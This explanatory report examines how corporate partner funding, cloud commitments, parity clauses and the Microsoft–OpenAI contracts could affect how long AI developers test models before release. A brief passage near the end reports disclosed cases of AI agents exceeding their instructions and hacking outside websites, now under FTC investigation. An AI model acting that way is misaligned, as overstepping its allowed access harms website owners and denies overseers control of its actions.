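# Corporate partner funding of AI developers and the incentive to deploy quickly

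## How AI developers pay for training, and why the source of the money could affect release dates

In corporate partner funding, a large technology company invests in a company that trains general-purpose AI models and also acts as its supplier or distributor. The best-known developers with such backing are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in one or both. They also rent computing power in their data centres to the developers, a service called cloud computing, and sell access to the developers' models. Nvidia, another investor, designs chips used in those data centres.

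Partner funding matters for safety because it could change the length of the period between the end of training and deployment, when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company. During this period, the developer tests the model for faults and dangerous abilities. Fixing any problems it finds takes time, which costs the developer money. There are serious arguments that partner funding could shorten this period, and serious arguments that it could lengthen it.

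### Why the bills come before the revenue

To train a model, a developer runs data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model. The developer can't sell the model until this work ends. The final training run is the smaller part of the expense. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute (the chips, data centres and power that models need) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu put the share of final runs at 23% and 12%.

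Buildings and chips must be paid for even earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Whoever provides the $38 billion must do so before any customer pays, and will usually want a long contract from the developer in return.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, triple the figure a year earlier. But The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend more cash than it takes in, by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion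 in 2027. In February, OpenAI told investors to expect future compute spending of around $600 billion. By July its estimate was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

Anthropic is closer than OpenAI to covering its costs from revenue. Its operating loss for a quarter was $567 million, against $13.5 billion at OpenAI, according to figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about $12.1 billion on compute for research and for serving customers combined, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported, so the common statement that training costs more than developers earn does not hold for Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute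 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It has also promised to buy far more compute in future years than its present revenue could cover.

### What the financing terms mean

Equity is part ownership of a company. The investor has no right to repayment and gains or loses as the company's value changes. A convertible note starts as a loan and turns into equity later, often at the next funding round or the IPO. Such notes can distort a company's accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic had to file before selling shares, attributes an $80 billion "loss" to the rising share price, which forced the company to revalue its notes, rather than to money it had spent.

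Cloud credits are an investment in kind: the partner gives the developer an allowance to spend on the partner's own computing services. A tranche is one instalment of an investment, which the investor often pays only when the developer has met a stated condition. (Lenders also use the word for layers of a debt that rank differently for repayment.)

Other terms require the developer to pay. In a cloud commitment, the developer promises to buy a set amount of computing services from a provider, usually over several years. If the contract is take-or-pay, the developer pays even for capacity it doesn't use. A revenue share gives the partner a fixed percentage of the developer's sales. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud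 Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes equity, revenue-sharing rights and cloud commitments in these partnerships. The cloud commitments return much of the partner's investment to it as sales, which the staff call circular spending.

### Five channels from funding to release dates

Partner money could speed up deployment in five separate ways, and a deal can involve one without the others.

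Fixed bills create the most direct pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of these in cloud purchases alone, much of it payable regardless of usage. But most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut back or leave at little or no notice. A company whose costs are set years ahead and whose income could fall next month has good reason to keep releasing better models. Most of Anthropic's computing also earns nothing yet. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A debt to an ordinary bank would create the same pressure, which depends more on how large and inflexible the bill is than on who is owed the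 money.

Some payments depend on milestones. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to the prospectus exhibits described in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). If a developer were slightly short of such a target and had a new model ready, delaying the release could cost it the instalment as well as the month's sales, and the temptation to launch would grow as the deadline approached. Much depends on what the milestone measures, though, because launching a model early does not help meet a condition such as the delivery of equipment. The lenders behind one large purchase of chips for Anthropic are releasing their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

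Contracts may also contain terms about launches. A parity clause requires a developer to offer a model on its partner's cloud no later, and on no worse terms, than elsewhere. This makes a cautious, staged release harder, because a developer that wants to start with its own customers may have to open the model to the partner's customers on the same day. The clause does not set a release date, so a developer can delay the model everywhere at once without breaching it. FTC staff also found that partners could build the developers' models into their own products. Once a partner has planned a product around a coming model, postponing the model disrupts both companies' schedules.

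A partner can try to influence the release decision directly. FTC staff described partner rights that include consultation, possible influence through board seats, and access to a developer's financial and performance data. A partner with a revenue share loses income during every month of delay and can see that loss in the figures. The developer may also hesitate to disappoint the company from which it needs next year's chips. At Anthropic, at least, any pressure from these partners would have to come through money and supply rather than formal voting power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, and Rijo notes a cap of 12% on Amazon's stake.

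Finally, the personal wealth of founders and employees could affect release dates. They own shares or options whose worth depends on the company's valuation, which investors base largely on expected growth. A late model could lower the price at the next funding round or at an IPO, just when staff hope to sell, so the people deciding on a release date may stand to lose a lot of money by delaying. Partners add to this incentive by investing at ever higher valuations, but it exists in any start-up with valuable shares. Staff also have a reason not to rush, because a disastrous release would destroy the value of their shares.

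### What a month of delay costs

A hypothetical example shows how much the compute contract adds to the cost of waiting. A developer has finished a model that would bring in R = $1.0 billion a month in new revenue and use C = $0.4 billion of compute a month. Launching earns R − C, or $0.6 billion a month. If the developer waits and can return the unused compute, it earns and pays nothing, so each month of delay means giving up $0.6 billion in profit.

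If the contract is take-or-pay, the developer owes the $0.4 billion even if it waits, but it can use the idle chips for other work, such as research, and recover a share a of their value. It loses the remaining (1 − a)C, which brings the full cost of waiting a month to R − aC, or $0.8 billion if a = 0.5.

| Compute contract | Result if it launches | Result if it waits | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
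| Unused compute can be returned | +$0.6bn | $0 | $0.6bn |
| Take-or-pay, half the value recovered (a = 0.5) | +$0.6bn | −$0.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Take-or-pay, nothing recovered (a = 0) | +$0.6bn | −$0.4bn | $1.0bn |

In the middle row, three-quarters of the cost is profit that any developer would forgo, whoever financed it. The contract adds the other $0.2 billion, an amount that depends on the market for compute. When chips are scarce, a developer can easily find uses for them, so *a* is close to 1 and take-or-pay adds almost nothing. This seems to have been the case in April 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry was still buying too little compute to meet demand. In a slump, *a* would fall, and the contract would add the most to the cost when revenue was lowest.

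Exit clauses do little to reduce a developer's computing bill during a short release delay. According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic's contract for SpaceX computing clusters costs $1.25 billion a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The clause limits what Anthropic would owe if demand collapsed. For a delay of a month or two, however, the contract works much like take-or-pay, because the notice period would outlast the delay.

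The example also treats a month's revenue as permanently lost. If the model would sell for a year whenever it came out, a month's delay would mostly postpone the income, which costs much less. The revenue is lost if a competitor's better model will end sales on a fixed date, so competition can raise the cost of delay even when no partner is involved.

A company guided only by its own accounts will wait if the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of waiting. Let d be the amount by which a month of testing lowers the probability of a serious failure. Let F be what the failure would cost the company, H the harm to everyone else, and s the share of that harm that comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The company waits if

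d × (F + sH) > cost of waiting.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that F is $20 billion, H is $100 billion, and the company bears none of the outside harm (s = 0). With returnable compute, it waits only if testing cuts the probability of failure by more than 3 percentage points. Under take-or-pay, with half the value recovered, the threshold rises to 4 points. If the company had to count all $120 billion, still under take-or-pay, it would wait for an improvement of about 0.7 points. Between 0.7 and 4 points, it launches even though a month's testing would prevent more expected harm than the month costs. This comparison leaves out what users lose by going without the model. Most of the gap comes from harm the company does not bear, and take-or-pay widens it somewhat.

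For the worst accidents, s may be small, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Directors who take that duty seriously would give weight to harm to others even where no court would make the company pay for it.

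### The case that a rich partner buys patience

One argument is that partner money makes caution possible, because a developer with a rich backer can afford a quarter of poor sales, while one with no reserves has to sell whatever it has. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Without any revenue, the remaining money would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or a little over one year if compute spending kept quadrupling annually. A three-month delay to fix a model is short compared with either period.

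Lenders have also been willing to wait for revenue when a partner backs the developer. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies some of the chips' components and technology, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a limit, if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. Some of that difference reflects the order of repayment rather than Broadcom's promise, but the promise clearly lowered the cost of early funding. The deal meant Anthropic didn't have to raise the money up front, but it also committed the company to five years of lease payments.

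Partners also have reputations to protect, which could lead them to use their influence in favour of delay. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud services to businesses and governments that expect safety and reliability, and a harmful model sold through their platforms could endanger contracts worth far more than a few months of model sales. If a failure in the invented example would cost the partner $10 billion, and the partner could make the developer take that loss into account, the threshold for waiting under take-or-pay would drop from 4 points to about 2.7. A partner could use its consultation rights to ask for more testing, or write tests into the contract as a condition of selling the model.

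How long this patience would last depends on the partner's own finances, which are under more strain than they were. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. A partner that is borrowing to build data centres has more reason to want revenue from them soon. Even if a developer has enough cash to delay a launch, its board may not use it that way. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that directors should "fund the pause" by having the finance chief work out, before they approve a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations, cash and staff pay.

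### Evidence that would separate the two views

The time between the end of training and release is a better measure of whether partner funding hurries deployment than the release date alone. Partner money lets a developer train a model sooner, so the model will probably come out sooner even if testing is not cut short. If developers time releases to meet fixed bills and milestones, the interval should shrink as their commitments grow, and launches should cluster just before funding deadlines. If partner money instead allows developers to wait, the best-funded ones should test the longest, and should be most willing to delay when they have just raised money.

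Records of particular disputes would be even stronger evidence. Emails, board minutes and sworn testimony can show whether the partner pressed for the launch, asked for further tests or stayed out of it when a safety team asked for more time. A company's public assurances about safety are less useful because they are compatible with the partner having pushed for a quick release or not. If developers with no outside corporate partner release just as fast after just as little testing, competition alone may explain the pace.

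Outsiders can learn more about a developer from a delay when the developer stands to lose more by it. A developer that holds back a model while it has plenty of cash and no deadline might not do the same with a payment at stake. How much it stands to lose depends partly on its contracts, particularly on whether a delay for safety reasons suspends a deadline or a payment. Outsiders can seldom check these terms. Even the FTC staff, who had legal power to demand information from the companies, had to aggregate or anonymise some of what they published to protect trade secrets.

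## What US regulators found in three partnership contracts

In January 2024, the FTC voted to send compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study even when it isn't planning an enforcement case. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report on the three partnerships in January 2025.

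In its orders, the commission asked how much influence each company had over its partner, including over decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products. The commission may therefore hold documents about release decisions, but the public version of the report contains very little about them. Staff blacked out names, figures and whole sentences, and they often attributed a term only to "at least one" partnership, so a reader may learn that a clause exists but not whose contract contains it. Staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned readers not to assume that other partnerships have the same terms.

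The sums of money in the report come from press articles and company announcements, not from the confidential contracts.

| Partnership | Reported investment by January 2025 | Reported cloud commitment by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, not counting any promise tied to the second $4bn invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

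These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's two commitments totaled at least $7 billion, and it has since promised at least $475 billion in cloud purchases.

### Money that returns to the partner

Internal documents confirmed that several of the partnerships share revenue as well as equity or profits. According to press accounts that FTC staff cite, this includes revenue from the developer's own API. A partner with a share of that revenue earns money from a new model even when the customer doesn't use the partner's cloud.

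The cloud commitments return money to the partner more directly, through circular spending. Under its September 2023 contract with Amazon, Anthropic reportedly had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon agreed to invest in that round. Suppose providing $4 billion of computing costs Amazon $2.5 billion (an invented figure). Amazon gets its $4 billion back as sales but spends $2.5 billion providing the service, so its stake in Anthropic has a net cost of $2.5 billion.

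Circular spending weakens the argument that a large investment lets a developer delay a release. Money the developer has promised to spend on computing can't also serve as a reserve for salaries and rent during a quarter without a new model. But a developer that postponed a release could still meet its commitment by doing more research, because developers could spend the money on training and data storage as well as on answering customers' requests.

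At least one partner publicly claimed to have negotiated its investment separately from the cloud contract. The internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One partner listed the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal.

According to another internal document, the partner expected to "make back our Capex", meaning its capital spending on data centres and chips, even if the developer ran out of money and defaulted, because it could sell the capacity to other customers or use it itself. The document calls a default improbable. Part of the assumption behind the calculation is blacked out, so outsiders can't check it.

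Protection of this kind can make a partner more willing to take risks. Suppose a cautious plan would earn the partner $2 billion with certainty, while a faster plan would earn it $6 billion half the time and bankrupt the developer the other half. If bankruptcy left the partner with $10 billion of useless data centres, the faster plan would lose the partner $2 billion on average. If the partner could resell all the capacity and lost only $1 billion on its shares, the faster plan would earn it $2.5 billion on average, and the partner would prefer that plan.

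The same protection could also make a partner more patient, because it doesn't need an early launch to recover its spending. A partner has little reason to hurry the developer if it earns most of its return from cloud fees, but more if it hopes for a large rise in the value of its shares. The developer has no such protection, since it still owes what it promised to pay.

The partner's calculation also depends on how easily it could resell the computing capacity. Resale would have been easy in 2024, when Microsoft told investors it was short of AI capacity. But if the developer failed because demand for AI had collapsed, other customers would want less computing too. Custom equipment is harder to resell. Microsoft built a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and FTC staff noted other developers might struggle to adapt their models to it.

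### What partners know and why developers can't easily leave

At least one contract let the partner's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. Partners varied in how much they used these rights. Advance notice of a launch gives a partner time to object or to ask about test results, but the FTC report doesn't describe a partner doing either.

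One partner viewed the developer's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A partner also wrote that the relationship gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning its data centres. If a partner builds capacity based on a developer's forecasts, a late model can leave some of it idle.

Several contracts gave the partner access to the developer's models and technical methods, and some included rights to test or sell the technology. At least one partner regarded the deal as a "bridge" until its own models could compete, so it may be supplying a developer that it hopes to overtake. One partner remarked that the developer saw it as a competitive threat. A developer in that position has a reason to release models quickly that it would not have if its investor were a pension fund.

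In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged engineers, who could spend most of their time at the other firm. One company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document described an interest in having senior employees work with the partner on tasks such as making models run faster and supporting training. The developers also met regularly with partner staff to fix technical faults that were blocking their work. Such help can lead to an earlier launch even if safety tests are not shortened.

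Leaving a partner takes time and money. Documents showed that partners gave developers computing discounts well above some publicly advertised rates, though staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their own clouds, and a developer that switches to another type of chip has to rewrite the software that controls its chips. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the work was still going on in December 2020. A developer in this position can't credibly threaten to leave within a few months, which gives the partner more bargaining power whether it wants a faster launch or more testing.

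### The parity clause

FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively contained a parity clause, the contract term most closely tied to release dates. The developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or draw customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there.

One partner listed the kinds of parity it had sought in an internal document. Its "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as the developer's own service. It also wanted equal features, customer support, regional availability and prices, equal pay for salespeople who sold the model, and equal marketing. The partner may not have won all of these requests. They show that it was worried about losing customers to the developer's own service, which is a different concern from wanting the model by a particular date.

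If the amount of work is fixed, a parity clause can delay the developer's own launch but can't bring it forward, because the developer has to wait until both its API and the partner's cloud are ready. Suppose the API is ready on 1 March, but the partner needs until 22 March to install the model in its data centres and connect it to its billing system. The developer loses three weeks of sales, though it can use those weeks for more safety testing with little further loss. If it had made the same promise to two cloud companies, it would have to wait for the slower one.

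The parity clause works differently when the partner is ready first. Suppose the developer's safety team asks on 20 March for another month. By then the partner may have reserved chips, briefed its sales staff and told important customers what to expect. Without the clause, the developer might have delayed its own launch while the partner was still preparing. Because the clause makes the launch a joint commercial event, the developer must instead explain any delay to a company that owns part of it and supplies its computing. The two companies may also have to agree on a date before the final test results are in, so that the partner can prepare, and a serious problem found late would then upset both companies' plans.

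FTC staff did not publish the wording that would show whether the clause also obstructs a staged release, such as a trial with a few vetted customers on the developer's own API. The contract may well contain an exception for trials.

The clause probably gives the developer extra time for testing when the partner's engineers finish last, but adds to the pressure to end safety tests when those finish last. Staff published no launch schedules or correspondence that would show which is more common. They did find that one developer reportedly intended to put its models on partners' clouds before offering them through its own services, so the partner may sometimes set the launch date even without a parity clause.

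### Objections from two commissioners

Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report but dissented from Section 5, in which staff discuss how the partnerships might affect competition, including switching costs, access to chips and skilled workers, and the partners' use of sensitive information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He noted that the staff had said the same, and he advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

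The criticism is partly fair, because staff did not gather evidence from competitors or customers, and much of Section 5 concerns what partners might do rather than what they had done. But the commissioners did not dispute Section 4, which describes the contracts, including the parity clause, the revenue shares and the document about recovering capital spending. The claim that developers find it hard to leave relies more heavily on Section 5, although the 17-month migration had already happened.

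Both commissioners thought the partnerships mattered. Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and that the commission should prevent those companies from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) proposed further study of whether contracts between these companies might include design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. Researchers could also study whether the contracts include terms on safety tests and delays.

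### The British merger decisions

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to see whether any counted as a merger. Under UK law, the investor must have gained at least "material influence" over the other company's policy, the lowest of three levels of control. The deal must also be large enough, measured by the target's UK turnover or by the two companies' combined share of a UK market. The turnover threshold was £70 million at the time of the Anthropic cases.

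In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold and the CMA could not find a market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It recorded, however, that Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management, advise them and raise concerns on significant business issues.

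The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and it had no seat on the board. It had consultation rights under a side letter, a supplementary agreement first signed in October 2022, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing from more than one supplier and sold its models through several channels. Most of the contact between the two companies was technical, and their internal documents gave no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests. This is reasonably good evidence against pressure from Google up to 2024, but we can infer little from it about the period since then, in which Anthropic has taken on far larger commitments.

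Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took much longer to resolve. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the authority invited comments in December 2023, formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review that change, so the CMA would have had jurisdiction only if Microsoft had moved from influence to control.

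The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing, and that it used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI also approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the public text doesn't give the reason. A partner may therefore slow some deployments for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

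At first, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide resources between research, safety work and commercial products. But in September 2024 it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position as leverage. The CMA still saw evidence that OpenAI developed its models independently, and judged that changes to the computing contract in January 2025 had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft.

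### What a competition inquiry leaves unexamined

Competition authorities usually regard faster product launches as good for customers, and the CMA listed bringing models to market faster among the possible benefits of these partnerships. By that standard, waiting three extra weeks for a partner's cloud is a disadvantage, even if the developer uses the time for testing. A finding that a partnership is not a merger does not establish whether it harms competition, as the CMA pointed out in the Microsoft case, and it does not address safety.

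In a blog post on the US study, FTC staff listed six areas for future research, including access to data, cloud fees, the sharing of information within the partner companies, and whether partners might steer customers towards their own models. None of the six concerned safety tests or release dates. Neither authority published how long each developer had tested its models, or whether a partner had ever asked for an earlier or later launch. It is also unclear from their published findings whether a delay for safety reasons suspends a parity clause or a cloud commitment.

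Other competition authorities began examining the partnerships at about the same time. In January 2024, the European Commission said it was considering whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. In February, France's competition authority opened an inquiry that also covered Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

The FTC has since begun an investigation that does concern safety. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the commission confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The companies had recently disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation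 had started earlier that year and also covered METR, which evaluates AI models. By mid-October, the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on AI safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Such records could show what a developer knew about a model's faults when deciding to release it.

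## Microsoft and OpenAI: how the contract changed from 2019 to 2026

FTC staff withheld most of the terms of individual contracts, but many of those between Microsoft and OpenAI have since become public. The two companies announced the main points of a new agreement in October 2025 and of an amendment in April 2026. Details of the older contracts emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two of its leaders and Microsoft, in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026.

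At first, two safeguards limited what Microsoft could gain from OpenAI's success. One was a cap on investors' returns, and the other was a clause that would end some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built a sufficiently powerful AI. The companies had removed both by the end of April 2026.

### Three investments, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2017 its founders realised that further progress would take a "big computer" and began to discuss for-profit ways to pay for it, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which could accept investors' money. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of that $13 billion by June 2026, according to the annual report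 figures in CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

OpenAI originally presented Microsoft's money as a way to avoid commercial pressure. In its July 2019 announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. But OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology itself, and it later became a large product company.

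Besides the money, Microsoft supplied cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. GeekWire reported that Nadella called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. In return, Microsoft received technical know-how and an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, starting with the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

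Nadella described three sources of income from the deals: OpenAI's payments for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), a share of profits, and a return on Microsoft's equity in OpenAI. In their announcements, the companies describe the second as a share of revenue. A delayed release would mainly reduce the last two, since OpenAI also pays for Azure while it trains and tests a model.

Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. It could take part in "major decisions" that affected its ability to sell the technology, which would seem to include a decision to postpone a model. Reports of the testimony do not include an example of Microsoft using this right to change a release date, and they do not make clear whether Microsoft could block a decision or only comment on it.

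Nadella testified that Microsoft was responsible to its shareholders and had negotiated the best deal it could get. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Nadella feared depending on a supplier that might outgrow his company, which explains why he wanted access to OpenAI's technology as well as a financial return.

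### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, it capped each investor's return at a multiple of the money invested, which was 100 times for the earliest investors. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to raise money without letting investors own most of the wealth that a very powerful AI might create.

Microsoft's return was probably capped at a much lower multiple. In January 2023, its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. According to a footnote, that figure would rise 20% a year from 2025. The scheduled increase suggests that $92 billion was the contractual ceiling rather than a forecast of OpenAI's sales. If so, the ceiling would have reached $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten.

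A cap on returns can make an investor more cautious. Suppose a careful plan would earn Microsoft $60 billion with certainty, while a faster plan would have an even chance of earning $200 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the faster plan is worth $100 billion on average, so Microsoft would prefer it. With a cap of $92 billion, that average falls to $46 billion, so Microsoft would choose the careful plan.

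This works only when the possible returns exceed the cap. An investor far below its cap gains as much from an extra sale as an uncapped one, so the cap gave Microsoft little reason in 2023 to accept a delay of a few months. A fixed cap can even encourage haste, because an investor who can receive only a set amount would rather have it soon. The cap's 20% annual increase removed that reason to hurry but weakened the limit every year.

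### The AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology developed before AGI. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones.

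The clause would have helped a cautious board at the most dangerous point, because once the board had declared AGI, it could have held back a new model without depriving Microsoft of anything in its licence. But OpenAI would still have needed computing power, most of which came from Microsoft in the early years of the partnership, so the board might have hesitated to use a right that would anger its main supplier.

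The charter's definition was also too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. Willison recounts a December 2024 report in The Information that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board. If The Information's account is right, the board could not have ended Microsoft's rights until OpenAI had systems that could generate those profits, however dangerous its technology was.

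The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early, or at least to threaten to, because a declaration would free it from Microsoft's claims. Microsoft reportedly worried about this (Fortune, 2025). The financial test reduced that risk but gave OpenAI an incentive to build highly profitable systems quickly, since only those could release it from the contract.

Microsoft, by contrast, stood to gain from disputing or postponing a declaration, and from selling as much as possible before one came. If it expected a declaration in three years, a three-month delay to a finished model would cut the time it had to sell that model under exclusive terms from 36 months to 33, a permanent loss of about 8%. Without an end date, the delay would mostly postpone the income. Microsoft would also want OpenAI to finish its best models before the declaration, because it could keep those. Until October 2025,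 Microsoft could not protect itself by building AGI on its own. The contract had barred it from doing so until 2030, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI never declared AGI, so the clause mainly affected bargaining. Nothing in the published testimony links the clause to the date of a particular release.

### October 2025: the cap goes and a panel arrives

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out what each side obtained.

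The restructuring gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, valued at roughly $135 billion, and removed the cap on its returns. If the 2023 memo did describe the cap, the ceiling in 2025 would have been about $110 billion, so the new stake was already worth more on paper than Microsoft could have earned under the old terms. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, records a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI in the year to June 2026, mainly because of the restructuring, after net losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two previous years. In the example above, removing the cap would make Microsoft prefer the faster plan to the careful one.

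Microsoft's licence now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not publish what those guardrails were. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its suppliers and customers. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the chance to supply computing before buying it elsewhere. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and it could serve US national security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. This last term matters for safety because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model if it later finds a fault.

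The companies also added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This addressed Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, but the announcement gave the panel no power to act if OpenAI made no declaration.

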